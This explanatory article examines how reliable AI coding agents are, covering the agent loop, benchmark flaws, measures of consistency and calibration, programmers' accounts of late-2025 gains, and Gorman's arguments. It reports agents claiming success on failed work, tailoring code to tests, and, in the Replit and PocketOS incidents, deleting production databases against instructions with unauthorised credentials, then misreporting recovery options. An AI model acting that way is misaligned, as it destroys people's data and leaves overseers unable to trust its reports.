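# How reliable AI coding agents are: task completion and false confidence across model generations

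## What coding agents do and what reliability means

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, reading and editing files, running commands and checking the results until it stops on its own. A programmer types a request in plain language, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and gets back changed files and a short message about what the agent did. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Each pairs a model with a harness, the software that supplies the model's tools, instructions and working memory.

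Since late 2025, many programmers have said that coding agents have become dependable. Others say that agents still announce success on broken work and that their output needs close human review. They disagree partly about the facts and partly because people use "reliable" for at least four different properties, and an agent can have one and lack the rest.

### The agent loop on one small bug

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how the loop works in Codex. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a description of the working folder and the user's request. The model then either outputs a tool call, such as a command to list the files in a folder, or writes a message to the user. If it outputs a tool call, the harness runs the command, adds the output to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to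 the model. This can happen hundreds of times in a single turn. The turn ends when the model writes a message without calling another tool.

A real bug makes this easier to follow. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reprints an issue from Django, a Python toolkit for building websites: "UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames". Django checks usernames against a pattern that ends in `$`. In Python, `$` matches the end of the text, but it also matches the spot just before a final line break, so a name with an invisible line break at the end gets through. The cure is to write `\Z`, which matches only the true end. The pattern occurs twice, in one validator for plain ASCII names and in another for names in any script (Unicode). An agent's run might go like this:

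1. It reads the issue, which is part of the prompt.
2. It searches the code for "UsernameValidator" and finds the file that holds both validators.
3. It edits the patterns.
4. It runs the tests that Django already has for this part of the code.
5. It reads the output. If a test fails, it returns to the editing.
6. It decides to stop. No outside signal is needed for this; the model just stops asking for tools.
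7. It writes a final message, perhaps that both validators now reject trailing newlines and that all tests pass.

If no existing test covers a trailing line break, which would explain how the bug survived, the tests in step 4 pass both before and after the edit. They then show only that the agent broke nothing they cover. To show that the bug is gone, the agent has to write a new test and confirm that it fails on the old code and passes on the edited code.

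The trajectory is the full record of such a run, including the reasoning, the commands, their output and the final message. Bolin notes that the main product is often the changed code, but every turn still ends with a message, which marks the work as complete from the agent's perspective. No step in the loop Bolin describes checks that message against the files. On a long task, the model may also write the message without access to the full history. Once a conversation passes a set length, Codex replaces it with a condensed version, so the final report on hours of work can rest partly on a summary of that work.

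### Wrong work and wrong reports

The code and the message are therefore two outputs, and either can be wrong without the other. If the agent corrects the ASCII validator but overlooks the Unicode one, the job is half done, and what happens next depends on the message.

| Case | In the Django example | What the user is left with |
|---|---|---|
| Done, and said so | Both patterns corrected; the message reports both | A finished job |
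| Done, but hedged | Both corrected; the message warns that the fix may not work | A check that finds nothing |
| Failed, and said so | One corrected; the message names the one that remains | A known remainder to finish or hand back |
| Failed, but claimed success | One corrected; the message reports both | A bug that the user believes is gone |

A false success is a claim of success on failed work, whether the agent was mistaken or had seen test output that contradicted the claim. It is usually the most harmful of the four outcomes. An admitted failure wastes the time spent on the attempt, but the user can act on it at once. A false success wastes that time too, and the user may then merge the change, build on it, and run into the bug weeks later in a different form, with the search for its cause starting from scratch.

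It also spoils the true reports, because a false "done" reads exactly like a true one. Take an agent that fails at 20 of 100 tasks. If it claims success every time, its message carries no information and the user must check all 100 results to find the 20 bad ones. If it owns up to 15 of the 20 failures and still claims all 80 real successes, only 5 of its 85 claims are false, about 6%. The agent is no better at programming in the second case, but it is far easier to work with. (An agent could also bring false successes down to zero by hedging on everything. That would be no use to anyone, so a fair test has to count the needless hedges as well.)

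Newer models draw the same complaint. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reported that early testers of OpenAI's November 2026 models ran into "premature task completion" despite impressive benchmark results. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but acknowledged that the user experience could still be better. Reports like these show that the problem still occurs, but not how often.

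People often use "hallucination" for both false success and code that calls a function which does not exist, but the two faults behave differently inside the loop. OpenAI's article shows what Python does when a name is missing. A test file for pylint, a program that checks Python code, tried to import a function called `get_annotation`, which did not exist. Python halted with an import error that gave the missing name, the file and the line. The name came from the test rather than from an agent, but an invented import causes the same error. An agent that runs its code receives the error as tool output and can repair the mistake on the next pass.

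Running the code does not catch everything an agent invents. Python generally raises an error for a missing function only when it reaches the line that uses it, and an invented fact, such as a wrong limit on how many requests a service accepts, may raise no error at all. Execution still catches a good share of invented code, but it does not catch a false claim that the whole task is finished, because the agent makes that claim in ordinary prose after the last tool call, and prose is not executed.

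### Benchmarks and hidden tests

Researchers can't rely on an agent's own report to count its failures. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them, so researchers can compare different agents on the same work. The verifier is the check that determines whether a task is done.

In SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark from 2023, each task starts from an issue that programmers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the repair, but not the tests. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. Others, called regression tests, pass before the repair and must still pass afterwards, to check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. A task counts as solved only if every test passes. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 problems that OpenAI published in 2024,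 after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 of them for unfair tests and unclear descriptions. *Terminal-Bench* (Merrill, Shaw and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle to command-line work. It has 89 tasks, each with its own computer environment, a solution written by a person, and tests.

The tests can be wrong too. OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers examining each one. It found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests were too narrow, like the pylint test above, which required a function called `get_annotation` that the issue never mentioned and a programmer could fix the problem without. Others were too wide. One task from the mathematics library SymPy described one bug, but its tests covered three. Because OpenAI chose problems that o3 had not solved reliably, the 59.4%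 does not apply to the benchmark as a whole. It amounts to about 82 problems, or roughly a sixth of the 500, and the audit did not cover the rest. Faulty tests can make scores too low, but scores can also be too high, because models had seen some of the solutions in training.

When a faulty test rejects correct work, an agent that did what the issue asked, and said so, is counted as a false success. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a related effect on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks. When only the other 26 were used, the agents' stated confidence matched their results noticeably better, which suggests that some of their apparent overconfidence came from errors in the benchmark.

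### Four meanings of "reliable"

Most benchmark scores measure average success, the share of tasks that an agent completes. The time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is also a measure of average success. Programmers who say that agents "just work now" normally mean that agents complete more of the tasks they are given.

An agent's average success rate doesn't show whether it succeeds every time on the same task. For example, two agents could both average 80%. The first solves the same eight tasks out of ten on every attempt and never solves the other two, while the second has an 80% chance of solving each task on each attempt. Over five attempts, the first agent solves 80% of the tasks all five times. The second does so for only about 33% of them (0.8⁵), although it solves nearly every task at least once. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with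 a score they call outcome consistency. For each task, they compute (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the success rate over repeated runs, then average over the tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The first agent therefore scores 1 and the second scores 0.36. An agent that fails every task also scores 1, so the score means little without the average success rate.

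They ran 15 models five times on each task and found that outcome consistency was low throughout and that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. This is good evidence that average success can rise while consistency lags, but it does not establish the same for coding agents in late 2026, because the tasks were customer service and general assistance such as web research, each benchmark used a single harness, and the newest models were from the generation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

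People also call a system reliable when its failures get noticed. Users notice when a program crashes on start-up, but they may not notice when it rounds some invoices incorrectly. A low failure rate is not very reassuring if all the failures are of the second kind. Rabanser and colleagues adopt the view from aviation and nuclear engineering that failing in expected ways is better than failing rarely but unpredictably. In one of their tests, they ask the agent after each task how sure it is and compare its answer with the outcome (calibration is one measure of the match). They argue that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may do well as an assistant, where a person reviews the output before it takes effect, but be unacceptable where nobody does. They credit this human review with the wide adoption of coding assistants despite their faults. The longer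 an agent works alone, the more output the reviewer has to check at the end.

Truthful reporting is the sense of reliability that matters for the table of four cases. It is not one of the framework's dimensions, which are consistency, robustness to changed conditions, predictability and safety. The confidence question comes close, but an agent might give a sensible 60% when asked for a number and still write, unprompted, that everything is finished. An agent that fails at half its tasks and always admits it does badly on average success and perfectly on truthful reporting, while one that completes 95% and claims 100% does well on average success and badly on truthful reporting. So a programmer who praises an agent for finishing more work and another who complains about a false "all tests pass" may both be describing the same agent correctly.

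### The models by date

Claims about reliability go out of date quickly, and a result means little unless the reader knows which model produced it. The release dates below for OpenAI's models come from endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, a table that volunteers maintain. The dates for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 come from Anthropic's *Release Notes*, the date for Sonnet 4.5 from its later *Release Notes*, and the date for Opus 5 from its *Release notes* for July 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* cover September 2026 onwards. The dates for Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 come from *Claude Opus 4.6* on headlessmode, a small personal site, and the date for Fable 5 comes from Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). According to Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to everyone on 13 October 2026, two weeks after the first announcement.

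"Codex" is OpenAI's family of coding agents, but some models also have it in their names, such as GPT-5.3-Codex. Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus run from smallest to largest, and Claude Fable ranks above them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable is the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos but has stronger safeguards. In OpenAI's latest pair, Astra is for the hardest projects and Sol is the cheaper model for everyday work.

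| Released | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February 2025 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Anthropic |
| 16 April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI |
| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | Anthropic |
| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic |
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | OpenAI |
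| 18 December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | OpenAI |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | OpenAI |
| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | OpenAI |
| 9 June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic |
| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic |
| 3 September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI |
| 22 September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic |
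| 13 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Google |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic |
| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI |

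## The case that agents became reliable in late 2025

In February 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI work at Tesla, wrote that "coding agents basically didn't work before December and basically work since". Simon Willison (2026), a co-creator of Django, reposted this on his blog, where he has collected ten entries under the tag "november-2025-inflection". Other experienced programmers made similar claims that winter, usually less bluntly. Most of them meant that agents succeeded more often on average, and some added that an agent could now work for hours without losing track of the task, which let them give it larger tasks.

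### Karpathy's change of mind

Four months earlier Karpathy had said the opposite. In an October 2025 interview, Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, he said nobody was using agents the way they would use an employee because "they just don't work". He had just spent a little over a month writing nanochat, about 8,000 lines of code that cover every stage of building a small ChatGPT-style chatbot. Agents had been little help because nanochat departs from common practice. For instance, it trains on eight graphics processors, which have to pool their results. Most programmers use a ready-made component for this, but Karpathy had written his own routine, and the models kept pushing him to use the standard component. They also added error handling he didn't want and called outdated functions. He said he could clean all this up, but "it's just not net useful".

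He did find agents good at boilerplate, the routine code that appears all over the internet, and he had partly used one to produce the project's report. He had also relied on models to write a Rust version of the tokenizer, which splits text into the pieces a model reads. He was fairly new to Rust, but he felt safe because he had tests and a Python version that he fully understood. For everything else he preferred autocomplete, where the programmer starts a line and the model finishes it.

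In late December, Andrej Karpathy wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer", in a post reprinted in *Are We In A Coding Overhang?*, an online essay from the same week. According to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*, he said in January that he had gone from about 80% manual coding and 20% agents in November to the reverse in December, and called this the biggest change to his workflow in roughly two decades.

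According to gu-log's *Programming is Becoming Unrecognizable* (2026), Karpathy's February post gave the example of a dashboard he wanted for analysing video from his home cameras, using a vision model on his own DGX Spark, a small AI computer. He typed the task in plain English. The agent worked for 30 minutes, got past the problems it ran into and delivered a finished dashboard. In The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents actually work*, he said the job would have taken a weekend three months earlier.

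### What other programmers handed over

Gergely Orosz, who writes a newsletter for software engineers, used the winter break to build features he had been putting off for months, including group subscriptions for companies and an admin panel. In *When AI writes almost all code, what happens to software engineering?*, Orosz (2026) says that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did "amazing jobs" on these mid-sized tasks. He released a few hundred lines to the live service his customers use.

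In *An AI agent coding skeptic tries AI agent coding, in excessive detail* (2026), the data scientist Max Woolf began with small scripts that collected information about YouTube videos, then tried progressively harder projects. By the end he was developing a Rust version of scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning, which he admits would normally be arrogant to attempt. He had been "trying to break this damn model" with jobs that would have taken him months, but the models kept getting them right. He complained that he couldn't say so in public without sounding like a promoter.

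In December, Willison ran his own test by having Codex with GPT-5.2 port JustHTML, a Python program that parses web pages, to JavaScript with as little effort on his part as possible. It finished in four and a half hours. The writer Paul Ford, who used to run a software consultancy, wrote in the *New York Times* that Claude Code "suddenly got much better" in November. He gave the example of a large, messy data set that he cleaned up for a friend and made easy to explore. In 2021, he would have charged $350,000 for that work, assuming it took a product manager, a designer and two engineers four to six months.

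The most measured account is *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, on the blog of the mathematician John D. Cook. Its author writes research software and can't specify it in advance, because writing the code is how the research gets done. The author roughly estimates that Codex helped with 20% of the coding effort in August 2025 and about 60% by early 2026. One new feature, which needed an unfamiliar algorithm and library, took four days with the agent instead of the two months the author would have expected. The author adds that "things are not always that rosy."

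Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code at Anthropic, reported the largest volume. He said that in thirty days he landed 259 pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase, and that Claude wrote every line. The pull requests added 40,000 lines and removed 38,000. That averages about 150 added lines each, but many may have been far smaller. *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* cites another Anthropic employee who described such changes as mostly small fixes. The count also leaves out any attempts Cherny threw away.

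### Which release made the difference

These programmers place the change in late 2025 but credit different models. In January, Willison credited "GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 in November". Opus 4.5 came out that month, but GPT-5.2 came out in December. In his September talk, *2026 in LLMs (so far)*, he instead paired Opus 4.5 with GPT-5.1, which did come out in November. *November Inflection* (2026), an entry on the software author Martin Fowler's website, also gives the wrong month for GPT-5.2. It quotes Adam Tornhill, who had been programming for almost four decades and says he wrote his last lines by hand "sometime in late 2025".

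Peter Steinberger, another well-known developer, would put the break at GPT-5.2. LeadDev's *Why GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.5 are a leap forward for coding* (2026) quotes him calling the step from GPT-5 and 5.1 "massive". Thorsten Ball, in *Here's a question I think about every day now*, picks Google's Gemini 3 rather than Opus 4.5. *An AI Odyssey* describes two jumps, one in the summer of 2025 and one in December and January.

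The disagreement over which model made agents reliable fits better with a run of good releases from several companies, which programmers tried at different times. If a single model had been responsible, its users ought to be able to name it. In *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* (2026), Willison recalls that which model was considered best changed five times in November alone, "depending mostly on vibes".

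### How steady progress can feel like a threshold

In Willison's version of the claim, the models got "incrementally better in a way that tips across an invisible capability line". This could happen because small gains at each step compound over a long task. If a task has 50 steps that all have to go right, an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish it in about 22% of attempts (0.97⁵⁰). At 99% per step, it will finish in about 61%, so a gain of two percentage points per step nearly triples the completion rate. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, which makes this effect smaller but doesn't remove it.

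Small gains in reliability can also cause large changes in use, because a programmer either uses the agent for a given job or doesn't. Someone who wants at least a 70% chance of success will delegate almost no jobs of a given kind to an agent that succeeds at 65% of them, but almost all of them once it succeeds at 75%. Willison describes such a cut-off in *Three LLM inflection points in twelve months* (2026). Before Opus 4.5, he had to correct Claude Code so often that it didn't clearly speed him up. With Opus 4.5, the default result was "generally the right thing", and he began using it every day. Karpathy's move from 20% to 80% agent-written code is also a change in how he works, and doesn't show that agents became four times as good.

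The timing probably made the improvement seem more sudden. Willison, Orosz and *November Inflection* all point out that programmers had free time over Christmas to try the new models. Anyone who had last seriously tried an agent in the summer saw the progress from several releases at once. Steinberger described his own surprise by comparison with May, when he was amazed if a prompt produced working code at all.

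Benchmark scores from the time were mixed. In the figures Willison collected on 19 November, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September, and the new GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored almost the same on SWE-bench Verified, at 77.2% and 77.9%, but on a newer version of Terminal-Bench they scored 42.8% and 58.1%. The Terminal-Bench comparison is probably more informative, because faulty tests left SWE-bench Verified little room to show improvement. It shows a real gain, but the models come from different companies, and 58% is still far from dependable.

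One commenter on *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* ran a standard statistical test for changes in the growth rate of task lengths measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The commenter found that growth sped up with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, and found no later change. This is weak evidence against a turning point in November, because the data available at the end of December included hardly any newer models.

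### How much the testimony can prove

There are good reasons to take these accounts seriously. Karpathy and Woolf had both been publicly sceptical, and Karpathy had suggested in October that the industry was overselling its models, perhaps to raise money. The developers had decades of experience between them, knew what good code looks like, and worked on different things with different tools. It would be odd for so many of them to imagine the same improvement in the same few weeks.

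But these people chose their own tasks, judged the results themselves and decided whether to publish. A programmer who tried Opus 4.5 over Christmas and got nothing useful from it had less reason to write about it, and might have blamed their own prompting. Karpathy encouraged that view in his December post by saying that failing to get the benefit felt like a "skill issue". Some programmers did report failures. One wrote in the comments on the same essay that Claude Code with Opus 4.5 left out the central step of an agreed plan, and that only the end-to-end tests caught it.

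The comparisons are also loose because the tasks differed. Karpathy's October verdict came from nanochat, which was unusual and tightly written. His February example was a home dashboard assembled largely from standard parts, which is much closer to the routine code he had already said agents could handle. Willison's port resembles the other October exception, the tokenizer, in that there was a working version to copy, and JustHTML also came with a thorough public set of tests. Woolf's scikit-learn project had an original to copy as well. So some of the most striking successes are bigger versions of jobs that agents were already fairly good at. This explanation fits Orosz's features and the research software in *An AI Odyssey* less well, and the reports on them are calmer. In *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, Addy Osmani similarly suggests that Karpathy's reversal may apply more to new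 or personal projects than to old codebases.

Tools and users changed along with the models, and nobody isolated the effect of each. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max became the default model in Codex, and OpenAI had trained it to keep working after the harness condensed a long conversation. A Codex user who updated that week got a new model and better handling of long tasks together, and couldn't have said which one helped. Liz Fong-Jones, an engineer at the software company Honeycomb, told LeadDev that people had learned to use the models more effectively and that there was "better tooling and guardrails" around them. Woolf gave his agents a detailed file of standing instructions, called AGENTS.md. Julio suggests in *The Skeptic Who Got Benchmaxxed* that this file may be the most underrated tool of all. When Woolf posted his article for discussion as minimaxir (2026), one reader objected that the best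 results came from combining such files with his own expertise, and that vague prompts had produced mediocre work.

A fair test would give the same tasks to an October model and a December model in the same harness, and have someone grade the results without knowing which model produced them. None of these programmers did that. Willison came closest by comparing Claude Code before and after Opus 4.5 on the kind of work he does every day, but his fullest account of the comparison dates from a year later. Memory simplifies events over time. In January, Karpathy said that edits and touch-ups made up a fifth of his December coding. Later in 2026, in a podcast summarised in *The End of Coding*, he said he had hardly typed a line "probably since December".

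Financial conflicts of interest are a smaller problem than they might seem, at least for the original claim. Cherny was describing his own employer's product, so his numbers deserve some skepticism. Karpathy joined Anthropic on 19 May 2026, about three months after his February post, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026), so only his statements about Claude since then are those of an employee. Willison's weblog has sponsors that sell tools for AI agents.

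Together, the accounts are good evidence that agents became much more useful to expert programmers around the end of 2025. They aren't precise enough to date the change to within a month or two, or to show how large it was. They also contain very little evidence about how often agents claimed success on failed work, since the writers mostly reported what they got done.

### What they still checked

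Developers who were enthusiastic about the agents still checked their work. Orosz read the code before he released it and made sure the tests passed, including new ones he had asked for. Karpathy, who said that agents "basically work", also wrote in his January notes that anyone with code that matters should watch them "like a hawk". He wrote that their mistakes had changed from simple syntax errors to "subtle conceptual errors that a slightly sloppy, hasty junior dev might do". The models made wrong assumptions and built on them without checking, and they didn't ask for clarification or point out inconsistencies. They might also write 1,000 lines where 100 would do, and shorten them only when he asked. Several of these faults mean that agents don't reliably tell the user when something is off.

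*An AI Odyssey* describes working in close discussion with the agent, partly to keep the code readable for people. It reports agents tailoring code to the tests and missing signs of higher-level problems. In one case, the agent cut a piece of code to less than half its size without changing its behaviour, but only after the author told it to.

Willison trusted agents conditionally, telling LeadDev that one could succeed if it had a "good enough specification" and a good enough definition of what the user wants done. He accepted that models still made things up, but thought this was manageable because a user can ask the model to fix its error. That works only once the user has found the error. Willison still wanted people involved for bugs that are hard to see. In a security audit that Willison (2026) described in September, he and a colleague split the work on most issues, with one producing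 tests that exposed the problem and the other fixing it. Two people therefore looked at each of those issues, in addition to agents running different models.

Dan Luu, a programmer who has used AI heavily since November 2025, writes in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding* that an agent will do something for which "you'd immediately fire" a human, and that he responds by starting a thousand more agents.

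### The same programmers in late 2026

A year on, Willison thinks the November models were the first of three turning points. The second came in June and July 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which, given a goal and the right tools, could keep working until it solved the problem. When he asked it to fix a display glitch in a web browser, it built its own way of taking screenshots to see what was wrong. He puts Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra in the same class. The third was the ability to make 3D models and games. In September he was still reassuring audiences that designing a fun game was a human job. Then he told Opus 5.5 that his strategy game was dull, and it spent 12 hours playtesting and rebalancing until he found the game "deeply entertaining".

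He hasn't decided whether Fable 5.2 is a fourth. In the three weeks before his November article, he published eight releases of his two main open-source projects, and he wrote that Fable could now build any software he could imagine and clearly describe. He had already said in January that he needed to describe the software clearly, and that was still true after the models had improved a great deal.

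Karpathy's latest example is far bigger than the camera dashboard. IBTimes UK's *AI Superstar Andrej Karpathy Lets Claude Write 45,000 Lines of Code* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 built him an interactive map of the United States from 31 public data sources in seven hours. Some areas are missing from the map. Reading all 45,000 lines at one line per second would take twelve and a half hours, longer than the agent took to write them.

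## The case that agents still need close supervision

Few people will read all the code behind Karpathy's map, so anyone who relies on it has to trust the agent or find a quicker way to check its work. Some programmers think both options are unsafe because agents still fail too often to do serious work unsupervised. Others think agents are dependable when a person or a program can check the result quickly, and weak otherwise, so for any job they would ask how someone could detect a failure.

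### Gorman's nines

In *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* (2026), Jason Gorman, who trains software developers, argues that agents are far from ready to run alone. He writes that anyone who has worked on high-integrity software, the kind that must almost never fail, knows that going from 90% to 99% reliability is "just as hard as it was to get ...", and that going to 99.9% is just as hard again. Engineers call these steps "nines". The step from 90% to 99% adds only nine percentage points of success, but it cuts failures tenfold, from ten in a hundred to one in a hundred. Gorman thinks people overlook this when they assume that, once a technology is 90% reliable, the last 10% will take only another tenth of the time and money.

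Small error rates compound over a long task, so an agent needs several nines at every step. In *Out-Of-Distribution Checks* (2026), Gorman gives the reliability of a single step, meaning one exchange with the model, as

*R* = 1 − (1 − *C*)(1 − *P*)

Here *C* is the chance that the model gets the step right, and *P* is the chance that a test or another check catches an error before it spreads. If both are 0.9, *R* is 0.99. The chance of getting through *N* steps with no uncaught error is *R* to the power *N*, so an agent can take ln *Q* / ln *R* steps, rounded down, before that chance drops below a required level *Q*. Gorman works this out for *R* = 0.99, and the other rows apply his formula to better agents.

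| Reliability per step (*R*) | Steps before falling below 90% | Below 99% | Below 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.999 | 105 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.9999 | 1,053 | 100 | 10 |

A single turn in Codex can include hundreds of tool calls. If each step has a 99% chance of avoiding an uncaught error, only about 13% of 200-step runs would finish without one. Gorman concludes that a person has to check the work every few steps. He argues that automated checks catch only the kinds of error somebody anticipated, while people can notice problems they weren't looking for. He also suspects that better checks eventually cost more than the longer runs are worth.

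Gorman calls this a hypothesis, and his formula penalizes errors more harshly than real work does. It counts every uncaught error as permanent, although agents can repair some of their own mistakes later in a run. Gorman rejects the idea that agents built on large language models (LLMs) can correct themselves, on the grounds that "LLMs don't learn," but this kind of repair requires only an error message in the prompt, not learning. The formula also weights a clumsy variable name the same as a corrupted payment record. An agent that completes half of its 300-step tasks has an effective *R* of nearly 0.998, however many mistakes it made and fixed along the way.

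By October, Gorman had gone further. In *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?* (2026), he writes that nobody has produced corroborated evidence of reliable long runs without human help, and that there are good reasons to think nobody ever will with this kind of technology. He suspects that some people who report such runs are lying and that others haven't noticed their code is broken. He calls the second case "silent failing", in which the agent builds on a false success.

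Gorman bases this partly on mutation testing, in which a tool deliberately adds small faults to the code to see whether any test fails. In the Django example, the tool might change `\Z` back to `$`. If every test still passes, the tests would also have missed the original bug. Such a gap makes hidden faults more likely but doesn't prove there are any. Gorman also cites a web browser and a C compiler from experiments by the Cursor and Claude Code teams, which he says didn't work. In August he had written more generously of agents building a browser that "kind-of sort-of" works. Willison's port shows that long runs can succeed, but one success is poor evidence of how reliably they do, which is the subject of Gorman's claim.

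### What another nine costs

Gorman's claim about cost is more favorable to agents than he suggests. Each extra nine of per-step reliability lets an agent complete tasks about ten times as long at the same success rate. If every nine costs the same, so does every tenfold increase in task length, and steady spending would let agents complete exponentially longer tasks.

METR's measurements look roughly like that, with the time horizon doubling every few months. A tenfold increase takes about 3.3 doublings, so if each doubling takes four months, Gorman's model implies another nine of per-step reliability about every 13 months. That pace is compatible with each nine being as difficult to gain as the last, but harder to reconcile with a point where reliability stops improving.

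Gorman's argument for a wall requires each later nine of reliability to take more effort than the one before, or to be worth less. He cites a graph by the software writer Steve McConnell in which the effort of removing defects rises steeply as a program approaches perfection. But effort per percentage point would rise even if every nine took the same effort, because going from 90% to 99% gains nine points and going from 99% to 99.9% gains only 0.9. Under the same assumption, the effort per step that an agent can run falls. A model developer can spread the cost of a better model over all its users, but each team has to pay for the checks that suit its own code, and those checks may well have the economic limit Gorman suspects.

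The pace of progress also doesn't settle whether agents can work without close supervision. AI companies have been spending more each year, so each additional nine of reliability (going from 90% to 99%, for example) could arrive on schedule and still cost more than the last. METR's best-known measure, the 50% time horizon, is the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, and that is a very low success rate for unsupervised work. In Gorman's model, the task length for 99% success is about one sixty-ninth as long, so an agent with a 50% time horizon of 24 hours would reach 99% only on tasks of about 21 minutes.

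Both lengths would grow at the same rate in the model, but Rabanser and colleagues found slow gains in overall reliability outside programming, which suggests that the rates might differ in practice. Benchmarks can't easily settle this because they are too small and contain too many errors. An agent with 99% reliability would fail about one of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, and a single faulty test could produce the same result. Measured progress therefore gives good reason to think that agents could eventually reach 99% reliability, but very little reason to think that they already have.

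### Two deleted databases

Gorman counts errors but does not account for how much damage each one does. Two incidents, one before and one after the supposed turning point, show how much an agent can destroy in a single step.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a platform for building software from plain-language descriptions. According to Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025), the agent deleted a live database holding data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did this during a code freeze, when nothing on the live system was supposed to change, and despite instructions not to proceed without human approval. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said it had run unauthorised commands and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part". It also wrongly told him that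 rolling the database back to an earlier state wouldn't work, but Lemkin recovered the data himself.

The agent's report was too pessimistic, because it described the loss as permanent when Lemkin could undo it. A user who believed the report might have given up on the data. Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing what he knew now, he would have challenged what the agent told him.

The second incident hit PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies, on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6, a model from the generation that programmers had been praising. Crane, the company's founder, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent was doing a routine task in staging, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a mismatch in its login credentials. It looked for an access token, which works like a password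 for software, found one in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosts PocketOS's data. The volume held the live database and its backups. The deletion took nine seconds, and Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026) reported an outage of more than 30 hours.

Abdelwahab confirmed on Railway's blog, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. When Crane asked why it had done so, the agent admitted the mistake, apparently truthfully but too late to help him. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* quotes its reply: "I guessed instead of verifying". In Crane's longer copy of the reply, the agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging.

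These confessions are weak evidence of what went wrong inside the model. The model generates them afterwards from the record of the run and the user's question, so the Replit agent's claim that it had panicked was a plausible story rather than an observation. The commands the agents ran are better evidence, and Abdelwahab reprints the one that deleted PocketOS's volume.

In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported another case, in which a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. These incidents show that written instructions don't reliably stop an agent, since Lemkin and Crane had both given their agents explicit rules. They don't show how often this happens, because uneventful runs don't make the news. Even a low rate could be too high for a company that can't undo the damage. If the chance of losing a database were one in 10,000 per run, a company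 that started 50 runs a day would expect to lose one about every 200 days.

### Dependable where results are quick to check

The second view starts from agents' uneven performance. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see "a growing chasm between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks". They agree that AI systems have made rapid progress on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check. For open-ended work, they point to the first results from CRUX, their project for testing agents on long and messy tasks. Frontier agents wrote AI research papers, and expert reviewers "unambiguously rejected" them.

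This evidence is narrower than the view it supports. Kapoor and colleagues are discussing whether AI can automate AI research, and bad papers don't show that agents also write bad programs. Showing that the gap is growing would also take repeated measurements, which they have only begun to make.

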